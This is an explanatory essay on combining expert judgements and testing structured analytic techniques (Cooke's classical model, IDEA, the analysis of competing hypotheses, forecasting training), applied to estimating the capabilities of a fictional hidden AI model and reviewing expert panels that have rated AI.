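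If the five analysts had separate evidence, it would be right to add up all five movements from 20 percent, which gives 64 percent. If they all saw the same evidence and differed only through noise, 27 percent would be reasonable. The five numbers are the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the analysts what they read. For a hidden model known mainly through a few leaks, it is safer to push the combined estimate very little past 27 percent, or not at all.

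### Weighting readers by their record

All these rules give every analyst an equal say. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organisers first write "seed" questions from the experts' field, with answers that the experts don't know but the organisers know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range she is 90 percent sure contains the answer. She then does the same for the questions nobody can yet answer.

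The model weights each expert by two scores, statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least as badly by chance. For example, if seven of ten answers fall outside an expert's 90 percent ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000. Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are compared with a flat spread over the range of everyone's answers. The model multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off, and chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions.

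Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is easier than combining their distributions, but it can give absurd results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider almost impossible. Combining the distributions keeps probability near both original ranges.

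The main test of the weights is cross-validation, which sets them using some seed questions and scores them on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied this test to 33 professional studies on subjects such as public health and ecology. Each run used 80 percent of a study's seed questions to set the weights, and the runs covered every possible split. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of 0.001 if the weights made no difference. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, the weighted panels did better in 42.

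The weighted panels outperformed equally weighted ones because they were more informative. In the 49 studies, their statistical accuracy on new questions was lower, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. In the earlier 33 studies, they were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Whether narrower ranges justify the lower accuracy depends on the user. A government that wants to avoid being surprised by a rival's model might prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

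Critics have objected to how Cooke's weights were evaluated. In his older studies, they beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used his own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. Cross-validation corrects only the reuse of questions. Tests that measure the distance between the panel's middle estimate and the truth avoid using his formula, but their results conflict. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which the weighted panel came closer in 74 percent of 75 million predictions, all from repeated splits of a few dozen studies. An earlier test that Cooke cites in *Response to discussants* (2008) found no significant difference.

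The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two experts. Cooke imagines two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days, spreading their probabilities evenly from 5 to 95 percent. For the first, it rains on 5 percent of the days she rated at 5 percent, 15 percent of those she rated at 15, and so on. For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50 percent and always rains when she says more. Cooke's accuracy score strongly favours the first forecaster, but the Brier score, where lower is better, favours the second (0.08 against 0.17). The second is underconfident, but she separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, which makes her the better choice for someone who wants to know which of several hidden models has a dangerous capability.

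Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether the weights work on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, reset the weights and scored the panel on the missing question. The weighted panel won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and it lands heads half the time. In a simplified version of the method, the two get equal weight. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the second's weight. The panel then gives the missing tail a 32 percent chance instead of 50. The same thing happens whichever toss is removed. Cooke instead set the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half, in both directions, and the weighted panel won 20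 of 26 comparisons. These came from only 13 panels, so they are weaker evidence than 26 separate studies would be.

Cooke is right about the bias, but he also wrote or co-wrote most of the favourable evidence. Another problem, visible in his own data, is that the weights can be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gave 560 ways to choose the 13 questions that set the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one choice, and seven of them went from no weight to all of it depending on the choice.

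The cut-off may be the cause. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts answering 20 related seed questions. With the optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the panel gained little or nothing over equal weights on new questions. Without the cut-off, the panel's error score was 13 to 19 percent lower than with equal weights. Cooke mentioned in 2008 that some practitioners already set the cut-off low enough to include every expert, and that this had worked well despite fitting poorly with his theory.

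Hanea, McBride and colleagues report a more basic objection in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, which is that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues tested this with 49 studies. For each study, they created 1,000 shuffled panels by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among the experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. If the differences between experts were just luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95 percent of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. So some experts are better at judging their own uncertainty, at least across one set of seed questions, but the test cannot show that the same people are better on questions that nobody can check.

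Asking experts for full distributions may matter more than weighting the experts. Cooke and colleagues compared the median estimates from three methods on 570 questions. The common practice of averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with Cooke's weights. Errors were therefore only about 13 percent larger with equal weights than with Cooke's weights, even though Cooke's weights had been set using the same questions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the correct answer of 200.

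None of these panels judged AI. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) treated language models as the experts and applied Cooke's weights to them. Equal averaging and majority voting were competitive when all the models were strong, and the weights helped most when some were unreliable. A panel on hidden capabilities could use seed questions about the benchmark scores of models due for release within weeks. An expert who does well on these questions may still be poor at judging a secret project, so mild weights without the cut-off would be sensible.

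### Keeping readings independent

Discussion among analysts can reduce individual errors, for example when one of them knows that a leak is a forgery. It also makes the remaining errors more alike. Suppose five analysts' errors have a standard deviation of one step and a correlation of 0.5, and discussion lowers the standard deviation to 0.8 steps but raises the correlation to 0.9. The formula gives their average a standard deviation of 0.77 steps before and after the discussion. But the spread between their answers falls from 0.71 to 0.25 steps, so the group looks much more certain even though its average is no more accurate.

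The Delphi method, with its rounds of anonymous feedback, limits this effect by keeping the experts apart. It originally sought consensus, though many modern versions don't require it. Hanea and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that accuracy often improves over the rounds, but that experts can also converge without becoming more accurate. Gains in accuracy seem to depend on sharing the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. Written feedback also makes misunderstandings hard to clear up. For example, analysts may exchange numbers for three rounds without noticing that they disagree about what counts as "a week's work".

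Some organisers add a meeting for this reason. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the OECD's methods for rating AI, held a three-hour online discussion after the first survey and then invited the experts to revise their ratings. In one of the studies, nobody revised their ratings, although experts had often said during the meeting how they would change them. Organisers who want second estimates should collect them before the meeting ends.

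The IDEA protocol has a discussion between two private estimates. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert researches the question and answers alone. For the probability of an event, she gives a lower bound, an upper bound and then her best estimate. The bounds come first so that she doesn't anchor on her best estimate.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them, online or in person, with a facilitator. They share sources and check that they all understand the question in the same way.
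3. Each expert gives a second estimate anonymously, so nobody has to defend an earlier answer or agree with a senior colleague.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The protocol doesn't prescribe a rule, so they can use equal weights or Cooke's.

Hanea and colleagues used the protocol with groups of about ten people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in 2011. They acknowledge the common worry that discussion makes experts' errors more alike, but argue that it also helps experts understand the question better. This benefit is probably large for AI capabilities, because people use terms such as "autonomous" in so many ways. The first private estimates are still worth keeping, because comparing them with the second shows how much the group moved and toward whose estimates.

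Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony address another source of correlation. An analyst impressed by Northlake's chip purchases may read an ambiguous leak as a sign of strength, so her judgements of the two items are no longer independent. The three researchers designed their mediating assessments protocol for strategic business decisions. It breaks a judgement into parts and delays the overall verdict. The organisers first list the factors that matter. For Heron, these might be computing power, the record of Northlake's public models, the work outsiders have inspected, and staff testimony. Different people then assess each factor on its own evidence, preferably by comparison with similar cases, and without seeing the other assessments. The group discusses the assessments and forms an overall judgement only after all of them are finished.

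Unlike Cooke's model, the protocol allows intuition at the end, on the theory that it is more reliable once people have seen all the separate assessments. Two groups could therefore draw different conclusions from the same assessments. The protocol also separates only the assessors, who may still share sources. If the chip figures and the claims about Heron's performance come from the same former employee, two analysts could rely on him without knowing that they share a source, so the group should compare sources before it reaches a verdict.

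## Controlled experiments on whether structure reduces bias

Agencies have usually adopted structured methods for analysts because the methods sound sensible. In 2004, after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, Congress made American agencies use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to keep analysts from settling too early on one explanation, though hardly anyone had tested them. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on one of the best-known techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses, and found little or no benefit. Brief forecasting training and simple averaging have done better. These experiments used invented tribes, crimes and world politics, and none concerned AI.

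### What a fair test needs

A fair test randomly assigns analysts either to use the method or to work as they like. If analysts could choose, the more careful ones might pick the structured method and make it look better than it is. The comparison group must also be unfamiliar with the method. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) points out that in several earlier experiments, some supposedly unaided participants already knew the technique and may have used it.

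The researchers also need to know the right answers. They can invent a problem and calculate the correct probabilities, or they can ask about real events and wait. Invented problems give exact answers immediately but are tidier than the ones analysts meet at work. With real events, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, because someone who gave 70 percent to something that didn't happen may have judged the odds correctly. Researchers therefore need many questions, and often years, to distinguish skill from luck.

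A test should measure bias, noise and accuracy separately, because a method can improve one and worsen another. For example, confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can produce either noise or statistical bias across a group. Suppose five analysts start with different hunches about Heron, Northlake's fictional model, and each reads the evidence as support for her own. Their errors point in different directions, so the result is mostly noise, and averaging removes much of it. If they all start with the same hunch, the result is statistical bias, and averaging doesn't help. A technique could therefore eliminate every analyst's confirmation bias without making the group's average more accurate.

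Finally, the experiment has to be large enough, and someone has to check that the participants followed the method. With 25 people in each group, a test has about a 40 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 64 people in each group, and most experiments on structured techniques have been smaller.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

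Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the technique to counter confirmation bias. An analyst using it lists all the possible hypotheses and the relevant evidence, then draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working row by row, she rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She removes items that don't help to distinguish the hypotheses and adds up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. She then checks whether her conclusion depends on a few critical items, reports the conclusion, and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

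Applied to Heron, with invented ratings, the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Heron can do a week's work alone | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Northlake bought 40,000 high-end chips | 1 | 0 |
| Outsiders confirm three day-long pieces of work | 2 | 0 |
| An anonymous employee says Heron does a week's work | 2 | −1 |
| Northlake has stopped hiring software engineers | 2 | 0 |
| Northlake still gives week-long jobs to its engineers | −2 | 2 |
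| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

The technique ranks "Heron cannot do the work" above "Heron can do the work", although four of the five items of evidence fit the second hypothesis better. Suppose each of those four is twice as likely if Heron can do the work as if it cannot, and the fifth is a quarter as likely. If the items are independent, together they multiply the odds that Heron can do the work by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ¼ = 4.

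Heuer ignored supporting evidence because he wanted analysts to work by elimination, as scientists do when they try to refute a theory. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, think this misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A single fact can rarely refute a claim about a particular country's weapons or company's model.

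The technique also leaves "consistent" undefined. It could mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, or just that the two seem to go together. Small differences in how strictly analysts use the ratings can also reverse the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three rate each item against A at −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst rates each item against B at −2, for a total of −6, and ranks A first. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, and gets a tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases, gives B a total of −3, and ranks B first.

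Nor does the technique have a place for base rates, meaning how common each hypothesis is before anyone looks at the evidence.

### A test on working analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. They randomly chose 25 to take half a day's training in the technique and told them to use it. The other 25 worked as they liked and took the training afterwards.

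Each analyst read about a man captured in an invented region. Its four tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, make up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts saw how common 12 traits were in each tribe (for example, 90 percent of the Conda are under 40, but 10 percent of the Bango are) and which of these traits the man had. They gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the traits are independent, the correct answers are 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent. The man's traits are 2.25 times as likely in a Conda as in a Dengo, but there are 1.5 times as many Dengo, so he is about 1.5 times as likely to be a Conda as a Dengo.

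The technique did not make the analysts more accurate. Its users missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the unaided analysts and 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups of analysts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The 95 percent confidence interval for the technique's effect runs from a 2-point decrease in error to an 11-point increase. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the technique did harm, but it makes a large benefit on this task very unlikely.

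Analysts who used the technique were also no better at ranking the hypotheses, which defenders could say is a fairer test than judging probabilities because Heuer meant the technique for ranking. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one was 0.29 with the technique and 0.24 without it, both low.

Both groups also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100 percent. The total averaged 177 percent with the technique and 154 percent without it, so each tribe got an average of 44 percent with it and 39 percent without it, when the average should have been 25. This upward bias was the only bias the experiment measured directly, and it was worse in the group that used the technique. It accounted for 73 percent of that group's error and 50 percent of the unaided analysts' error, a statistically significant difference.

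The training made analysts much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings of usefulness correlated 0.68 on average with a standard measure, compared with 0.17 in the unaided group. But this knowledge didn't improve their estimates. Unaided analysts who judged usefulness well also gave more accurate probabilities, while there was almost no such relationship among the technique's users. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows makes analysts think hard about each item but leaves them with a crude rule for combining them.

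Dhami and colleagues read the same 50 analysts' written notes. Only five of the 25 trained analysts counted inconsistent evidence alone, as the technique requires. Nineteen counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which is probably wiser. Only three of the trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the unaided analysts. An analyst who ignored the sizes but got everything else right would rank the Acanda as the most likely of the four tribes, when they are actually the least likely.

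The trained analysts were also less consistent. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale the same way to every item, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. All 16 unaided analysts whose reasoning Dhami and colleagues could follow to the end reached conclusions that matched their reasoning. The coarse scale also produced ties, with 20 of the 25 trained analysts ranking at least two tribes equal, compared with three of the 16 unaided analysts.

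Nine of the 25 trained analysts named the Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 unaided analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group.

Because so few analysts followed every step, the experiment tested the technique as people use it and is weaker evidence of how it would work if they used it as Heuer intended. Dhami and colleagues accept this. They also note that the British defence ministry's handbook has altered the technique. In that version, analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores, which is effectively a different method.

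### What recalibration and averaging achieved

Mandel and colleagues then tried two corrections that required no further work from the analysts. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to the nearest set that added up to 100 percent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so each falls by 5 points, to 15, 25, 35 and 25. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, 61 percent below the original. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

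Someone who knew nothing about the man and gave each tribe 25 percent would have missed by 13.5 points on average, slightly less than the typical analyst did even after the adjustment. Averaging also pulls random numbers towards 25 percent, and Mandel and colleagues found that it reduced the error of random answers by about as much as it reduced the analysts' error. They warn against crediting all of the improvement to the wisdom of crowds.

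The analysts did know something, though. Their combined error of 9 points is well below 13.5, and their combined ranking of the tribes became steadily more accurate as the groups got bigger, while random answers did not improve this way. Any study of averaging should include this comparison with ignorance, especially when the correct probabilities are close to equal.

### Tests with messier evidence

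*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment whose evidence was more like real intelligence than that in the captured-man case, where the man had taken a truth serum and every figure the analysts saw was exact. In the experiment, 227 Canadian graduates from an online panel judged six graffiti cases in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check, with a finding described as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants graded with the Admiralty code.

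Before seeing any cases, the participants put numbers on these terms. On average, they thought a claim graded A1, the best possible grade, had an 83 percent chance of being accurate. They gave 59 percent to a C3 claim and 44 percent to an F3 claim, which comes from a source whose reliability nobody can judge. These figures made it possible to calculate what each participant ought to conclude from her own readings of the evidence. Suppose she takes "likely" to mean 75 percent, F3 to mean 55 and A1 to mean 95. The background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist, the F3 informant agrees, and the A1 informant says he is in a gang. The odds that he is a street artist are:

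3 × (0.55 ÷ 0.45) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.19, or about 16 percent

These cases had no true answer, so the experiment could test whether people were consistent but not whether they were right. The technique did not improve results on any measure. The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, so a consistent person would have given mirrored answers within each pair. People who used the technique departed from this by 22 points and the others by 18, a small difference at the edge of statistical significance. Structure therefore made judgements slightly less repeatable here, although agencies often assume that it at least makes them more so. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that each extra step, with its undefined terms, added some noise.

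Both groups were also far too cautious. By their own readings of the evidence, their answers should have been 33 points away from 50 percent on average. Their actual answers, adjusted to add up to 100 percent, were only 13 points away.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared Heuer's technique with a method based on the separate parts of Bayes' theorem. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence, and Heuer's technique made their probabilities less coherent. People using it tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Averages of the participants' answers were less accurate after they used the technique than before, and the difference grew with the size of the group. Adjusting and averaging the answers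 again produced large gains.

Other experiments have measured whether the analysis of competing hypotheses reduces confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, by Lehner and Adelman, found that it did so in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. The study had only 24 participants, split between four conditions. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith tested the version that the British government teaches, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Karvetski and Mandel report that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. By Whitesmith's calculation, though, her test had only about a 45 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) applied the technique to criminal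 evidence. Participants leaned towards the evidence of innocence whether or not they used the technique, so there was no confirmation bias to reduce, and those who used it did not apply it properly.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues compared flexible with structured support for reasoning and argued for the flexible kind. Their structured method had no matrix and let supporting evidence count, so the comparison provides little evidence about Heuer's technique.

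David Mandel co-authored all the papers that measured accuracy or coherence, and he has criticised structured techniques for years. His experiments are careful, and independent researchers also found no clear benefit for experienced analysts. But their tests were small or measured something other than accuracy or coherence, so the case against the technique would be stronger if an independent group repeated the tribe experiment with more analysts.

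### Training forecasters

The largest experiments on improving judgement took place in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes an earlier study in which experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance, on questions such as whether Gorbachev would be ousted. It also describes a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report that called for agencies to systematically track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. Tournaments do this by asking questions with clear deadlines and scoring every answer.

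Some of the forecasters took a course of less than an hour called CHAMPS KNOW, an acronym for its guidelines. The first guideline covers comparison classes, which are similar past cases that can give a forecaster a starting probability. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that the course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with the control group, consistently over four years. A forecaster who would have scored 0.20 without the training would score between about 0.18 and 0.19 with it. Cognitive ability and practice also contributed to accuracy, largely separately.

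This gain is modest, but it took very little effort to achieve and held for real events. The course also taught people to get base rates from comparison classes, a step that Heuer's technique leaves out. Unlike a rule-bound method, the course teaches people better habits but leaves the final judgment to them.

### Less bias, less noise or more information

The course was meant to remove biases, but a better Brier score doesn't show that it did. People's forecasts can improve because they stop leaning in one direction, because they stop reacting to things that don't matter, or because they learn more. The Brier score splits exactly into parts that reflect these changes:

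Brier score = variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes + bias²

The variance of outcomes depends on the questions, so the forecaster can't change it. Covariance measures how much her forecasts move with the outcomes, and it grows as she gains information. Noise adds to the variance of her forecasts without adding to the covariance. Bias is the difference between her average forecast and the share of events that happen.

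Suppose half of a long list of claims about AI models are true. An analyst who knows nothing and answers 50 percent each time gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A second analyst knows enough to sort the claims into two equal groups, one 70 percent true and the other 30 percent true. She answers with those percentages and scores 0.21. If her mood randomly moves each answer up or down by 20 points, this adds 0.2², or 0.04, to her score, which makes her no more accurate than the first analyst despite her information. If she had instead answered 10 points too high on every claim, that bias would have added only 0.01 to her score.

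In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a more elaborate statistical model to make this kind of separation in the tournament data. It treats variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes as information and variation that doesn't as noise. They applied it to three things that had made forecasts more accurate: training, putting people in teams, and identifying the best forecasters. Noise reduction played what they call a surprisingly consistent role in all three. Two of the researchers, Barbara Mellers and Ville Satopää, told Knowledge at Wharton that noise mattered much more than they had expected.

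Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blogger's summary of the results, reports that training reduced noise a little and teamwork reduced it a lot, however far ahead people were forecasting. Teamwork also gave people more information for short-range forecasts and reduced bias in long-range ones. The training, which was designed to correct biases, seems to have worked mainly by making people's forecasts less erratic.

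The same group applied the model to ways of combining forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), finds that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, and more complex Bayesian formulas also reduce bias and extract more information.

Analysts can reduce noise in their estimates of hidden capabilities without knowing the true capabilities, but the easiest ways to reduce noise do little about bias.

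### The defenders' reply

Defenders of structured techniques say these experiments have little to do with real analysis. Several used students, engineers or members of the public. Those that used working analysts gave them a short paper exercise with exact figures, while an analyst at work may spend weeks on many contradictory reports. Mandel and colleagues agree that their task was unrealistic but reply that it should have been easier than real analysis, and they see no reason why a technique that fails on a simple problem would succeed on a harder one.

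This reply is only partly convincing. The American government's handbook claims that the technique is especially useful when there is a lot of information to absorb, and people can keep track of three informants, or perhaps even 12 traits, without a matrix. More importantly, the experiments told people what the possible hypotheses were. In the tribe experiment, all 25 of the unaided analysts identified all four, so the technique could not help by making them think of one they had missed, which could be its main value in practice. An analyst who has never considered that a company might be exaggerating its model's abilities to attract investors will not correct that mistake by scoring her evidence more carefully. Whether the technique makes people think of such possibilities is still unknown, but an experiment could test it.

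The other defence is that structure helps with accountability even if it doesn't make analysts more accurate. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the technique for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave an audit trail of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. Investigators of an intelligence failure would rather have a matrix than a confident paragraph. But in the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 matrices pointed to a different conclusion from the one the analyst reached, and investigators who took one of these as a record of the analyst's reasoning would be misled. A supervisor could still have noticed the mismatch by comparing the matrix with the conclusion, and asked about it.

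An audit trail also doesn't require Heuer's scoring rule. Analysts could list each piece of evidence with its source and explain how it changed their estimate. That record would be more useful to an inquiry than a column of negative numbers.

Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for some supporters' further claim that the matrix helps teams discuss their differences without making them personal. In one experiment, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of the technique, and confirmation bias persisted in every kind of group. The bias was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the technique reduced the bias.

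### What carries over to AI

The least risky lesson to borrow is to ask analysts how likely a system is to reach each threshold on a capability scale. If they instead give a separate probability for each level, they will probably make the tribe analysts' mistake, and their answers will add up to far more than 100 percent. Heron's analyst gave 85, 35 and 5 percent for at least a day's, a week's and a month's work. That implies 15 percent for less than a day, 50 percent for between a day and a week, 30 percent for between a week and a month, and 5 percent for a month or more. These must add up to 100 percent as long as her answers fall from each threshold to the next.

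Each answer could still be too high. In the graffiti cases, the probabilities people gave to "gang member" and "street artist" added up to 113 to 121 percent on average, and the total rose with the amount of supporting evidence. An organiser could guard against this by asking some analysts for the chance that Heron can do a week's work and others for the chance that it can't.

The experiments also suggest that rules should spell out any step that matters. Heuer's technique has no instruction about base rates, and only three of its 25 users in the tribe experiment took them into account. It also has no instruction for treating evidence from a common origin, and its users counted the same information twice. The rules for rating Heron cover both, with a fixed starting level and a limit on repeated reports.

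The effect sizes in these experiments can't be assumed to hold for estimates of hidden AI capabilities. Tournament forecasters had regular feedback, which people who estimate hidden capabilities rarely get. The analysts in the tribe experiment also knew that their evidence was true, whereas AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their models' capabilities when they want investment and to understate them when they fear regulation. In Whitesmith's experiment, the possibility of deception affected people's judgements of credibility more than anything else she measured.

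A stepwise scale with minimum standards of evidence could still work despite the poor results of Heuer's technique, which leaves its central term undefined and has analysts ignore half of the evidence. A good scale would avoid both problems. But trained analysts who skip steps in a matrix may also skip steps in a scale. No controlled experiment has compared such a scale with free judgement. One would need about 130 randomly assigned analysts and files on AI systems whose capabilities became known only later.

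## Panels of experts and language models that have estimated AI capability

Several organisations have asked structured panels to judge AI. The panellists were computer scientists, security specialists, practised forecasters or language models. They rated published techniques, imagined future models, or predicted scores that the organisers already knew. None estimated a secret system whose abilities later became known.

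### Computer scientists and an adult skills test

In 2016 the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, which covers literacy and numeracy. Baret and colleagues describe this pilot and the revisions that followed. The experts met for two days and judged whether AI could solve each of 113 questions, answering yes, no or maybe. They agreed to assume that a team had one year and $1 million to build a system from current techniques. Any capability rating needs a condition like this, because a system's best realistic performance depends on how much work people put into it.

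When the OECD repeated the exercise in 2021, it found that experts interpreted the question differently. Some judged whether AI could solve the specific items, while others treated the items as samples of a broad ability and judged whether AI had that ability. Two experts with identical beliefs about the technology could therefore give opposite ratings. Some experts also thought $1 million was unrealistic for a commercial project.

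For later studies, the OECD wrote a document explaining, with examples, what each test measured and what made its questions hard. It also asked experts to imagine a single system that could handle the whole test. These changes only partly improved agreement among the experts. Agreement was higher in 2021–22 than in 2016 on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy questions, and kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was generally low.

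Yet the experts' written reasons and discussion in 2021 suggested that they broadly agreed about AI's numeracy. Baret and colleagues blame the mismatch on unclear instructions and on gaps in the experts' knowledge. For example, a language specialist who hasn't heard of the latest advance in computer vision may rate AI too low on a question with a picture. These gaps mostly push ratings down, because experts don't take into account systems they don't know about.

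The experts' agreement is harder to check than their disagreement because project staff inferred it from comments and a meeting. The experts never submitted revised ratings, so some may have just deferred to more confident colleagues.

Recruitment was also difficult. For a study using a school science test, the OECD approached 170 experienced computer scientists, and 18 completed the survey. Among those who had shown interest, more than half agreed to take part when offered €800, compared with fewer than one in five when offered only co-authorship. People in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy. This problem would be worse for a panel on hidden capabilities, since it would lose the people who have used the unreleased models.

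The OECD moved most of its effort to benchmarks and formal tests, partly because the experts kept citing them to justify their ratings. That work contributed to its five-level scales. The OECD still sees a role for expert judgement where no direct measures exist, as is usual with a hidden model. But its own experts had relied on benchmarks and tests, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well experts would do without them.

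### From a benchmark result to an attack

SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, asks experts a different question: if a model can solve a certain task, how much would it help an attacker? Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
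2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark results.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given result.
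6. Combine the answers by simulation, repeatedly drawing random values that reflect the experts' stated uncertainty.

The factors multiply:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models and ran a human panel for one of them, a ransomware attack on small businesses. They invited 43 security specialists, and nine accepted. Each expert saw a benchmark task, assumed it was the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve, and estimated a factor in the model. Experts also said how confident they were that the truth lay within their range. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer privately before and after a group discussion. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) led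 the discussion online. Ten factors with five tasks each gave 50 sets of estimates.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and Murray and colleagues ranked them by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. They may have been unsure what the most advanced abilities would mean in practice, but probability estimates also have less room to differ because they cannot exceed 100 percent.

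Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they might if they respected their colleagues' opinions. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. They acknowledge that this does not test accuracy. It also assumes that everyone has the same information, so an expert with a good private source, who should be confident even when far from the average, would get a low correlation.

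One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, which would imply that AI hinders attackers. The expert had probably overlooked the baseline, and an online form could catch this mistake by asking for a reason whenever an estimate is below the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks. This may have been careless, but it would also be reasonable if the expert thought the benchmark was unrelated to the factor being estimated.

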